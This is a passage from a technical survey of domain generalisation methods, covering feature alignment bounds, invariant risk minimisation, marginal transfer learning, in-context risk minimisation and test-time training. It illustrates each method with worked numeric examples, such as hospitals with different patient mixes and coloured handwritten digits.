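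$$L_S+L_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

For the two hospital systems with perfect alignment, this gives only about 8 points, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always tight. They also ran experiments on three datasets of handwritten and street-number digits with different class frequencies. DANN's accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while its accuracy on the source kept improving. That fits the theorem, although other kinds of overtraining could produce the same curve.

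Alignment can also fail when class frequencies are equal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, describe four domains, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in the plane with standard deviation 1. The two source clouds are centred at $(-3,-3)$ and $(3,-3)$, and the two unseen ones at $(-3,3)$ and $(3,3)$. A point has label 1 if it lies to the right of its cloud's centre in the left-hand clouds, or to the left of it in the right-hand clouds. A single rule that assigns label 1 when the horizontal coordinate is between $-3$ and 3 is almost perfect on all four.

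Now suppose the encoder adds 3 to the horizontal coordinate of points on the left and subtracts 3 from that of points on the right. The two source clouds then coincide, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any prediction at a point is right for one source and wrong for the other, so a classifier's error rates on the two sources add up to exactly 1, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on the left cloud is wrong about every point in the right one.

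Labels from both sources would reveal this, because the total training error could not fall below 1. The learner could instead fold the plane down the middle, replacing the horizontal coordinate $x_1$ with $3-|x_1|$. This aligns the two clouds just as well and makes their labels agree, and it also works on the unseen clouds. But if both sources were left-hand clouds, the fold and the shift would fit the training labels equally well, and a learner that happened to use the shift would be wrong about nearly every point in the right-hand clouds. The same problem can arise in domain adaptation. Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with an unlabelled target, in which one rule solves the original problem perfectly, but after alignment any rule with zero source error has a target error of 1.

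One reply to both objections is to match the features class by class, so that positive X-rays have the same distribution of features at every hospital, and so do negative ones, however common each class is there. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes this for domain adaptation. In the four-cloud example, class-by-class matching rules out the shift but allows the fold.

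Class frequencies can still change the error after such matching, but by a limited amount. Yeom and colleagues bound the error on a held-out domain by the source error plus one term for the change in class frequencies and another for the change in features within each class. The first term multiplies the size of the change in each class's frequency by the source error within that class, then adds the results. Suppose a model misses 20% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients while the features within each class stay the same. The source error is 6.5%, the new error is 9.5% and the bound is 11.5%.

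Yeom and colleagues are less convincing on the second term. They bound the feature shift by the sum of an alignment loss, the scatter of the features and the diameter of the feature space. The shift is a Wasserstein distance, which can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold without the alignment loss and is no evidence that reducing this loss reduces the shift.

### One classifier that is optimal in every domain

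Matching features class by class still requires each class's features to have the same distribution in every domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) drops that requirement. Its motivating example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and fails on a cow photographed on a beach. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, which suggests that a learner should ignore it. Merging the two sets of pictures hides this variation.

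Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoder $g$ such that one classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every source domain at once:

$$\min_{g,\,w}\;\sum_{j=1}^nL_{P_j}(w\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}L_{P_j}(\bar w\circ g)\ \text{ for every } j$$

For common losses, this means that the average label given the features is the same in every domain where those features occur. The distribution of the features may change freely.

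Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and an effect $X_2$. The cause has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome is the cause plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the effect is the outcome plus noise of variance 1. The two source domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best prediction of $Y$ from the cause alone is $X_1$ in both domains. The best prediction from the effect alone is $0.952\,X_2$ in one and $0.976\,X_2$ in the other, so IRM excludes the effect. Pooled ERM gives the effect nearly all the weight because it predicts $Y$ more accurately in both domains. Min–max ERM has the same problem, since under mild conditions its solution also minimises some weighted average of the domain risks. Feature alignment also fails, because the variance of the cause differs between the domains.

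IRM gives up accuracy in the known domains in exchange for stability. At $\sigma^2=10$, predicting from the cause alone gives a mean squared error of 10, while predicting from cause and effect together gives 0.91. The stability helps if something changes how the effect arises. If a faulty instrument recorded $X_2$ as a million for everyone, the prediction from the cause would be unaffected, while the pooled prediction would be off by hundreds of thousands.

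The promise holds for unseen domains where the average outcome given its direct causes stays the same and the outcome's noise stays within a fixed range. These domains may change how any variable other than the outcome arises. Over all such domains, the predictor that uses only the direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk. In medicine, this allows for new scanners and a new mix of patients, but not for a new treatment that changes the outcome and is missing from the records, such as the surgical techniques that Dam and colleagues suspected in Amsterdam.

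Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the source domains implies invariance across all domains in a linear setting, where the inputs are a scrambled mixture of stable and unstable hidden variables. The source domains must differ enough, and there must be at least $d-r+d/r$ of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that the encoder keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that means 100 domains. They call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a nonlinear version.

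Checking that $w$ is optimal means solving an optimisation problem for every domain at every training step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty that takes less computation. They multiply the model's output by a number set to 1, and penalise the model if changing that number would reduce the loss in any domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time, while its colour predicts the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*. Pooled ERM's accuracy fell from 86.4% in training to 14.0% on the test domain, while IRM's fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. They chose each method's settings as Arjovsky and colleagues had, taking test-domain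 accuracy into account, which is impossible when the domain is truly unseen. The result therefore shows that the penalty can remove a shortcut, but not that a learner would know how strong to make it.

### How many domains invariance takes

Unstable cues can combine into a feature that looks stable. Suppose cows are on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, and next to a fence in 90% and 80%, and that each cue is missing from camel pictures as often as it is present in cow pictures. The number of cues in a picture then has the same relation to the label in both countries. A model that uses this number passes the IRM test and has a lower training error than one that uses only the animal's shape, so IRM selects it. The model fails in a third country where cows stand on beaches without fences.

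Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general form of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, the distribution of the stable features within each class is the same in every domain, while the averages of the unstable features vary between domains. If there are no more source domains than unstable features, then in general some encoder that uses unstable features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best truly invariant predictor. This is because each domain adds one equation that a misleading combination of features must satisfy, and each unstable feature adds one unknown. With more domains than unstable features, any linear encoder that satisfies the constraint and has some predictive power uses only the stable features. Learners working with images may not have enough domains for this, since an image may have thousands of unstable features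 and most learners have a handful of domains.

The easier-to-compute penalty introduces another problem because it measures only whether rescaling the output would help, so a predictor that is not invariant can satisfy it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple problems where the penalised method relies on the unstable feature even more than ERM does.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) reply in *Iterative Feature Matching* that a learner can need far fewer domains if it uses more information than IRM does. They keep the Gaussian model but let the whole covariance matrix of the unstable features vary between domains, with some randomness. IRM and ERM still need more domains than there are unstable features. With fewer domains, any linear classifier that does modestly well on all the source domains can be wrong at least half the time when the averages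 of the unstable features change sign.

Their algorithm divides the source domains into small groups and uses each group once. Each round keeps only the largest set of feature directions whose covariance within each class matches across the domains in one group. Unstable directions that match by accident in one group are unlikely to match in the next, which has its own random covariances. Because each round removes a constant fraction of the unstable directions, the number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unstable directions, up to smaller factors. If each round halved them, about ten rounds would be enough for 1,000 unstable directions.

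The guarantee requires unlimited data from each domain and linear mixing of Gaussian features, and the algorithm must be given the correct number of stable features. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption of random covariances. Chen and colleagues mention another algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under the same assumption, but they describe it as extremely brittle. The logarithmic number of domains is therefore evidence that matching covariances can extract much more from each domain than IRM does, but it is not an estimate of how many hospitals a real learner needs.

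### Combining alignment with other methods

Dong and colleagues argue that aligning features is only half of what a learner should do. They bound the probability that the average risk on the target domains differs from that on the source domains by at least $t$. For losses between 0 and 1, and with one free constant set to ½, the bound is

$$\Pr\big[|L_T-L_S|\ge t\big]\le\frac{\sqrt2}{t}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sqrt{I(W;P_j)}+\frac4t\left(\sqrt{\frac{I(Z;P)}{2}}+2L^*\right)$$

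The mutual information $I(W;P_j)$ measures how much information the trained parameters $W$ contain about source domain $j$, and $I(Z;P)$ measures how much the features $Z$ contain about the domain they came from. $L^*$ is the lowest average risk that any classifier can reach with those features. Training updates the parameters in gradient steps, so if the gradients have the same distribution in every source domain, the parameters will contain little information specific to any one domain. Matching gradients across domains therefore reduces $I(W;P_j)$, and matching features reduces $I(Z;P)$.

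The two kinds of matching are connected because the learner can match features only on the source domains, while $I(Z;P)$ concerns all domains. Dong and colleagues prove that the sources represent all domains reasonably well if the parameters contain little information about the sources, and gradient matching is meant to reduce that information.

However, the bound is informative only when $L^*$ is very small. For a gap of 10 percentage points, the $L^*$ term alone exceeds 1 unless $L^*$ is below 1.25%, and changing the free constant cannot lower it. On the coloured digits, a model that ignores colour has an $L^*$ of at least 25%, so the bound is at least 20. The combined method reached 70.6% on the test domain, five points better than IRM, but other methods that match only gradients did about as well.

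Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, ask how alignment fits with the advice to collect more varied domains. The two conflict in Albuquerque and colleagues' bound, because more varied sources enlarge the set of mixtures, which reduces $\gamma$, but are also further apart, which raises $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues resolve the conflict by sorting features into those with the same distribution in all domains, those that vary between the sources, and those that are constant across the sources but change in some unseen domain. They assume that the first group alone determines the label.

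Their bound has separate terms for each kind of unreliable feature. Alignment can remove the terms for features that vary between the sources, but not the term for features that only seem stable. New domains or altered images can reduce that term, but only if they vary those seemingly stable features. Altering images indiscriminately may not reduce it, and may push the sources further apart.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard stable features are to pin down. The training pictures contain only black cats and white dogs, and the unseen ones only white cats and black dogs. Under their definition, whether colour is stable depends only on how often each colour occurs. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both sets, so colour counts as a stable feature. The failure of a predictor that relies on colour appears in a different term of the bound, the one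 for changes in the labelling rule.

Another experiment mixed the visual styles of three source domains to create up to three new ones. Average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 62.3% to 78.1% on digits, from 75.1% to 79.3% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and from 61.9% to 62.8% on pictures of household and office objects. These gains support the advice to vary the training data, but the experiment does not test the bound itself, which contains a constant for how far the seemingly stable features shift in the unseen domain.

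## The case for a predictor that reads the test domain first

Invariant predictors leave out whatever differs between domains, but those differences may reveal what kind of domain a predictor is working in. Blanchard and colleagues took this view in 2011 and developed it in full in a later paper. Their motivating example is flow cytometry, a blood test in which a machine measures several physical and chemical properties of thousands of single cells. Before making a diagnosis, a pathologist has to separate one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, from the rest. Each patient's cells form a cloud of points when plotted by these measurements. The clouds differ from patient to patient, so the pathologist looks at the patient's whole cloud before drawing the boundary. Each patient is a domain, and a laboratory's archive of sorted samples supplies the source domains.

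A predictor can work in the same way if it takes two inputs, $f(P_X,x)$, where $x$ is the case to classify and $P_X$ is the marginal distribution of inputs in its domain. In practice, an unlabelled sample stands in for $P_X$. Blanchard and colleagues call this marginal transfer learning. The predictor's weights stay fixed after training, and only its inputs change from one domain to the next.

An example with two equally likely domains shows what the sample can add. In domain A, 80% of the inputs are 1, and the label equals the input 90% of the time. In domain B, 20% of the inputs are 1, and the label is the opposite of the input 90% of the time. An input of 1 comes from A with probability 0.8, so its label is 1 with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. An input of 0 comes from B with probability 0.8, so its label is also 1 with probability 0.74. The best rule that uses only $x$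 therefore always predicts 1 and has an error rate of 26%. Knowing the domain would reduce the error rate to 10%.

Suppose the predictor also has a few unlabelled inputs from the same domain. It guesses A if most of them are 1 and B otherwise, then applies that domain's rule. A wrong guess raises the error rate from 10% to 90%.

| Extra unlabelled inputs | Chance of guessing the domain correctly | Error rate |
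|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess from $x$ itself) | 80% | 26% |
| 1 | 80% | 26% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 11.6% |
| Domain known | 100% | 10% |

One extra input doesn't help because $x$ already provides as much evidence. Always predicting 1 is the same as guessing the domain from $x$ and applying that domain's rule. With an odd number of extra inputs, no rule has a lower error rate than the majority guess.

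### Turning a sample into an input

Most predictors take a list of numbers as input, and $P_X$ is a distribution. A simple way to convert it is to choose some features $\phi(x)$ of a single input and average them over the domain:

$$\Psi(P_X)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}[\phi(x)]$$

With a sample, the learner averages $\phi$ over the sample points instead. If $\phi(x)=x$, the result is the mean, which is 0.8 in domain A and 0.2 in domain B. The mean is not always enough to tell domains apart. In one of Blanchard and colleagues' test problems, each domain is an ellipse tilted at a random angle, and the label depends on which side of the long axis a point lies. All the ellipses have the same centre, so the mean gives no information about the tilt, but the average product of the two coordinates does.

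Kernels provide a rich set of features without anyone having to list them. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a similarity score that equals the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ for some set of features $\phi$, which may be infinite. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$, is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. Its features are so rich that two different distributions never have the same average feature vector. This average, called the kernel mean embedding, is essentially a smoothed histogram, made by placing a small bell curve on every sample point and averaging the curves. The learner can compute the inner product of two samples' embeddings by averaging $k$ over all pairs with one point from each sample.

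Blanchard and colleagues then use two similarity scores, $k_{\text{dom}}$ for domains and $k_{\text{in}}$ for single inputs. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, their classifier is a support vector machine whose score for a new case is

$$f(\hat P_X,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_{ij}\,y_{ij}\;k_{\text{dom}}\big(\hat P_X^{(j)},\hat P_X\big)\;k_{\text{in}}(x_{ij},x)$$

where $\hat P_X$ is the new domain's sample, $\hat P_X^{(j)}$ is the sample from source domain $j$, and training sets the weights $a_{ij}\ge0$. This is a weighted vote. A labelled cell from the archive counts for more if it resembles the new cell and if its patient's sample resembles the new patient's sample.

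Pooled learning is the special case in which $k_{\text{dom}}$ is always 1. If $k_{\text{dom}}$ were 0 for any two different domains, the learner would train a separate classifier for each archived patient, and none would affect predictions for a new patient. Between these extremes, Blanchard and colleagues let $k_{\text{dom}}$ decrease with the distance between two embeddings, for example as $\exp(-\|\Psi-\Psi'\|^2/2s^2)$. The plain inner product of the embeddings would be too restrictive because it would make the score linear in the distribution, so the score for an equal mixture of two domains would always be the average of the two domains' scores.

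### What the sample costs

The error bound for this method compares the average training loss $\hat L(f)$ with $L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)$, the average risk over domains when $f$ receives each domain's exact input distribution. The norm of $f$ measures how sharply its score can vary, so a limit $R$ on the norm does the same job as the complexity of a hypothesis class. Suppose that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the score, and that the kernels are Gaussian. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ with norm at most $R$ then satisfies

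$$\big|\hat L(f)-L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)\big|\;\le\;C\left(R\sqrt{\frac{\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{R}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $C$ depends only on the loss and the kernels. The terms in $1/\sqrt n$ also appear in the bound for pooled ERM, because the learner can still overfit to its particular source domains. If all the sources in the two-domain example were of type A, it would never learn B's rule, and with five sources the chance that they are all of one type is 1 in 16.

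The term in $m$ is larger than its counterpart for pooled ERM, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{mn}$. To prove the bound, Blanchard and colleagues first replace each estimated input distribution with the true one and then separate overfitting to cases from overfitting to domains, as in the proof for pooled ERM. The replacement makes the term larger because all $m$ predictions for a source domain depend on the same estimated embedding, so an error in that embedding affects all of them, and the proof does not use any cancellation between errors from different domains.

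Ten thousand hospitals with one patient each would therefore be excellent data for pooled ERM, but this bound would be vacuous. Intuitively, one patient is weak evidence of a hospital's mix of patients, although an upper bound cannot prove that the penalty is unavoidable. Data more often come from a few hospitals with many patients each. With five hospitals and 10,000 patients each, $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.01 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.45, so estimating the embeddings adds little to the bound. The remaining disadvantage is that a predictor that depends on the domain may need a larger $R$ than one that ignores it.

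The bound assumes that $f$ receives the target's exact input distribution, whereas a real predictor has only $m_T$ unlabelled inputs from the target. The lemma that Blanchard and colleagues use for the source samples also covers this case. If every kernel is Gaussian with width 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the score is at most

$$\big|f(\hat P_X,x)-f(P_X,x)\big|\;\le\;3R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m_T}}$$

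for all inputs $x$ and all $f$ with norm at most $R$. With $R=1$, scores lie between $-1$ and 1. At $\delta=0.05$, a sample of 100 inputs limits the error only to 0.58, while 10,000 inputs limit it to 0.06. More source data cannot reduce this error. Flow cytometry suits the method well in this respect, as the patients in Blanchard and colleagues' data have between 18,641 and 59,411 cells each.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove a consistency theorem: as $n$ and $m$ go to infinity, the learner's average risk converges to the lowest that any function of $P_X$ and $x$ can achieve, whatever meta-distribution the domains come from. The theorem requires $n$ to grow faster than $\ln m$ but no faster than some fixed power of $m$. The kernels must also be rich enough to approximate any continuous function of the pair $(P_X,x)$, and the penalty on the norm must shrink slowly enough.

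In the two-domain example this limit is a 10% error rate, while no predictor that uses only $x$ can go below 26%. Gouk and colleagues' lower bounds don't apply because they cover only learners that output a single function of $x$. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the limit may be high. It is guaranteed to equal the best error in each domain only where the inputs determine the labelling rule.

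### Learning the embedding

Computing $k_{\text{dom}}$ and $k_{\text{in}}$ for all pairs of training examples is slow on large collections of images, and fixed kernels on raw pixels measure similarity poorly. In *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) keep the averaging but train a neural network to produce the features. Their method addresses the problem that the best single predictor for all domains may be far from the best predictor for the target domain. They call this distance the adaptivity gap. Measured as a difference in risk, it is 16 percentage points in the two-domain example.

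The gap can be large even if some source domains closely resemble the target. In the example, about half of the sources are exact copies of domain A, but the pooled rule still has a 26% error rate on A because it minimises the average error over both kinds of domain.

Training has two stages. In the first, the learner repeatedly picks a few source domains and computes an embedding for each by averaging the features of some of its points. It then adjusts the network that computes the features so that other points from the same domains lie closer to their own domain's embedding than to the others. This stage needs no class labels, only a record of which domain each point came from. In the second stage, another network learns by ordinary ERM to predict an image's label from the image's features and its domain's embedding. At a new domain, the learner computes the embedding from a small unlabelled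 sample and changes nothing else.

Dubey and colleagues show that an embedding computed from $m$ points differs from the true one by an amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ measures how widely the features of points from one domain are scattered. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their error bound is

$$\big|\hat L(f)-L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)\big|\;\lesssim\;R\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}+\frac{R}{\sqrt n}$$

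The new factor is the scatter, $\sigma$. Halving it has the same effect on the embedding term as collecting four times as many points from every domain, and the first training stage is designed to reduce it.

The bound limits only the gap between training loss and average risk, so tightly clustered embeddings can still be useless. A network that gave every image the same features would have no scatter, but every domain would have the same embedding, and the second network could do no better than pooled ERM. Dubey and colleagues therefore also want the embeddings of different domains to be far apart, although that requirement doesn't appear in the bound. Their theorem also treats the embedding network as given, when in practice the learner trains it on the same source domains. With few sources, the network may learn features that separate those domains well but are uninformative about a new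 one.

### What domain information is worth

These bounds measure the cost of estimating an adaptive predictor from data. Zhu and colleagues study what it can gain at best. They write $M$ for any partial information about the domain, such as an unlabelled sample, and assume that it would add nothing about inputs and labels for someone who already knew the domain itself. Let $L^*_{\text{none}}$, $L^*_{\text{part}}$ and $L^*_{\text{full}}$ be the Bayes risks with $x$ alone, with $x$ and $M$, and with $x$ and the domain. Then

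$$L^*_{\text{none}}\;\ge\;L^*_{\text{part}}\;\ge\;L^*_{\text{full}}$$

A predictor that receives $M$ can ignore it, which proves the left-hand inequality. Under the assumption about $M$, a predictor that receives the domain does as well without $M$ as with it. A predictor that receives both can ignore the domain, so the right-hand inequality also holds.

The size of the gain depends on how often the information changes the best prediction, and on how confident the new prediction is. Let $f_0(x)$ be the best prediction from $x$ alone and $f_M(x)$ the best prediction from $x$ and $M$. The margin $\gamma(x,M)$ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given $x$ and $M$. Zhu and colleagues prove that

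$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_0(x)\ne f_M(x)\}\big]\;\le\;L^*_{\text{none}}-L^*_{\text{part}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[f_0(x)\ne f_M(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The proof looks at one case at a time. Where the predictions agree, the information gains nothing. Where they differ, the informed predictor chooses the most likely label and the other predictor chooses, at best, the second most likely, so the gain in accuracy is at least the margin. It can't be more than 1.

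In the two-domain example, with $M$ identifying the domain, the predictions differ in 20% of cases: when the input is 0 in domain A or 1 in domain B. The margin is always $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The gain therefore lies between 0.16 and 0.20, and it is exactly 0.16. With only two classes, the lower limit is always exact, because a predictor that doesn't choose the most likely label must choose the other one.

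A second theorem covers posterior drift. Suppose the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere. Take an input $x$ and draw two values of $M$ independently from those that can occur with it. If the best predictions under the two values differ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, averaged over inputs, then

$$L^*_{\text{none}}-L^*_{\text{part}}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

To see where the 2 comes from, let $\pi$ be the share of values of $M$ for which the informed prediction at $x$ matches $f_0(x)$. Two random values of $M$ both match with probability $\pi^2$, so their predictions differ with probability at most $1-\pi^2=(1+\pi)(1-\pi)\le2(1-\pi)$. The uninformed predictor therefore disagrees with the informed one at least half as often as two informed ones disagree with each other. In the two-domain example, $\varepsilon$ is $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, and the theorem guarantees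 a gain of 0.128. The true gain is 0.16.

The guarantee can be much looser when annotators split among several labels. Zhu and colleagues cite a sentence about old people's appearance that two of five annotators labelled very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. Suppose each annotator would always label it the same way, and that $M$ identifies the annotator. Two annotators drawn at random with replacement then disagree with probability 0.64, so the guaranteed gain on this sentence is 0.32. The true gain is 0.6, since the best single label would be wrong for three of the five.

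### When ignoring the domain costs nothing

The gain is zero if one function of $x$ gives the best prediction in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier and suggest that one exists for the most widely used image benchmarks. A sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same label, and the style is clear from the image alone. When domains share no inputs, a universal Bayes classifier always exists, because $x$ identifies the domain. If one exists for those benchmarks, that would explain why pooled ERM is so hard to beat on them.

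Domain information can still help a predictor from a limited class. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, inputs from the first domain lie between 0 and 2, with a positive label above 1, and inputs from the second lie between 4 and 6, with a positive label above 5. A flexible classifier can learn both cut-offs from $x$ alone. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so if 60% of cases come from the first domain, its best choice is 1. It labels everything in the second domain positive and has an overall error rate of 20%. If it also receives the domain as an input, it can shift the cut-off by 4 for the second domain and make no mistakes.

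Zhu and colleagues prove that this advantage vanishes as the class becomes richer, provided a universal classifier exists. If domain information improves a small image model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the labelling rule differs between domains, because a larger model might reach the same accuracy without the information. Under posterior drift, however, a larger model that receives only $x$ can't beat $L^*_{\text{none}}$.

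### Predicting from the earlier inputs themselves

Averaging the earlier inputs can hide a useful example. If a writer's 7 looks like other people's 1, one earlier 7 in the same handwriting may help more than the average of a hundred characters. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, therefore give the predictor the earlier inputs one by one instead of their average. They borrow the idea from large language models, which can adapt to the text in a prompt without changing their weights.

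In-context risk minimisation (ICRM) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each training step, the learner draws a sequence of labelled examples from one source domain. The network predicts each label from its input and the context, which consists of the earlier inputs in the sequence, without their labels. The learner then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss on the sequence. In a new domain, inputs arrive one at a time and the context grows, but the weights stay fixed.

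Gupta and colleagues argue that a predictor with context can find stable relations that pooled ERM misses. Suppose a pupil's test score is the pupil's reading time plus the average family income at the school, both in standard units, plus noise. Within each school, reading time and family income have a correlation of 0.5. Average reading time is the same at all schools, and average income varies between schools as much as income varies within them. A pooled regression on the pupil's reading time and family income uses family income as a stand-in for the school average. It gives reading time a coefficient of about 0.71 instead of the true 1, so its error grows at schools where reading time varies more. A regression that also receives the school averages finds the coefficient of 1. Arjovsky and colleagues look for stable relations by removing features, whereas here the stable relation appears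 only after adding one. Because Gupta and colleagues give the averages to the predictor directly, the example doesn't show that a transformer would work them out from a list of pupils.

ICRM is trained with cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictor that minimises this loss outputs the true probability of each label given $x$ and the context. With an empty context, this is the probability given $x$ alone, which pooled ERM also estimates. Gupta and colleagues call this "zooming out", and it means that an ideal ICRM predictor is no worse than pooled ERM on the first input from a new domain.

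The "zoom-in" theorem covers long contexts from domains like the source domains. It assumes that the relevant part of the labelling rule in domain $E$ at input $x$ depends on some parameters $\theta_x^E$, and that there is an amortisation function $b$ whose output, computed from $x$ and the unlabelled context, converges to $\theta_x^E$ as the context grows. The cross-entropy of ICRM then converges to that of the best predictor for domain $E$. In the proof, ICRM's uncertainty about the label is bounded below by that of a predictor that knows the domain, and above by that of a predictor that uses only $x$ and the output of $b$. As the context grows, the upper bound falls to the lower bound, so ICRM's uncertainty converges to the same value.

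The theorem rests mainly on the assumption that $b$ exists, which means that unlabelled inputs eventually determine everything relevant about how the domain assigns labels. Whether they do is the main question about any method of this kind. In the two-domain example, the share of 1s in the context is such a function, since it converges to 0.8 in domain A and 0.2 in domain B. If half of the inputs were 1 in both domains, no such function would exist, and the error rate would be 50% however long the context. Given the assumption, the theorem shows that an ideal learner that minimises the ICRM loss will do at least as well as one that has $b$, so nobody has to design $b$ or even know what it is.

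Gupta and colleagues also claim that every additional input in the context strictly reduces the cross-entropy. They assume that the inputs depend on the domain, and that the input and the domain together carry all the available information about the label. In the two-domain example, one extra input reduces the cross-entropy from 0.573 to 0.506, but the error rate stays at 26%. When the extra input matches $x$, the predictor gives its answer a probability of 85% instead of 74%, and when they differ, it gives each label a probability of 50%.

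The claim also needs the context and the label to be statistically dependent, a condition that Gupta and colleagues do not list. Suppose four equally likely domains combine the two input frequencies, 80% and 20%, with the two labelling rules in every possible way. The inputs still depend on the domain, as the theorem requires, but a context of any length reveals only the frequency of 1s. That frequency is now unrelated to the labelling rule, so the cross-entropy never falls. The proof does not cover this case because it represents the variables as a network and assumes that every open path between the context and the label is a real dependence.

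A further theorem allows target domains that differ from all the sources. It assumes two classes, each with a Gaussian cloud of inputs whose mean and covariance vary between domains. With unlimited unlabelled data from the target, a learner can recover both clouds but not which class each belongs to. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm tries both assignments and keeps the one whose parameters lie closest to those of some source domain. For example, if healthy patients average 1 and ill patients 3 on a measurement at the source hospital, and the target's clouds are centred on 1.5 and 3.5, the algorithm labels the upper cloud ill. If that is correct, its predictions are the best possible for that target. But if ill patients at the target averaged 1.5 and healthy ones 3.5, it would label both clouds wrongly. The theorem shows that unlabelled data can be enough in this setting, but because the algorithm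 is not ICRM, it does not show that a transformer trained on sequences would learn to use the data this way.

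## The case for updating the model on unlabelled test data

A predictor with fixed weights can respond to a sample from a new domain only in ways it learned from the source domains. If none of the source hospitals had a scanner that blurred its images, the predictor never learned what to do with blurred ones. Test-time adaptation lets the model keep learning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what current methods change. Some methods update only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, or small add-on modules. Others update every weight, alter the input, or add to a memory of stored examples.

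All of these methods need a substitute for the missing labels, and the theoretical question is when an update that improves the substitute also reduces the error.

### Training on a second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, train one network on two tasks at once. The main task is to recognise the object in an image. In the second task, a program rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. This task is self-supervised, meaning the program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the images. The two tasks share the network's early layers, and each has its own branch of later layers. Training minimises the sum of the two losses on the labelled source data.

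When a test image arrives, test-time training has four steps:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and turn them by known angles.
2. Take ten gradient steps that reduce the loss on the angles, changing only the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the changed shared layers and the original main branch.
4. Restore the original weights before the next image.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, which makes sense if the images come from a single domain or one that changes slowly.

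A one-weight example shows why training a model to predict angles might help it recognise objects. Suppose a single shared weight $a=1$ is the prediction in both tasks, and the correct answers are 2 for the main task and 3 for the second. With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the second task moves $a$ to $1+2\eta$. This improves the main prediction for any $\eta$ below 1 and makes it correct at $\eta=\tfrac12$. If the second answer were 0, the same step would lower $a$ and make the main prediction worse. The second task helps when moving the shared weight in the same direction reduces the error on both tasks.

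For a general model with weights $\theta$, let $g_{\text{main}}$ and $g_{\text{aux}}$ be the gradients of the main and second losses on one test image. Their inner product is positive if the two tasks agree, on balance, about how the weights should move. Sun and colleagues assume that this inner product is above some $\varepsilon>0$ and that neither gradient is longer than $G$. They also assume that the main loss is $\beta$-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance that the weights move. Smoothness gives

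$$\ell_{\text{main}}(\theta-\eta g_{\text{aux}})\;\le\;\ell_{\text{main}}(\theta)-\eta\langle g_{\text{main}},g_{\text{aux}}\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_{\text{aux}}\|^2\;<\;\ell_{\text{main}}(\theta)-\eta\varepsilon+\frac{\beta\eta^2G^2}{2}$$

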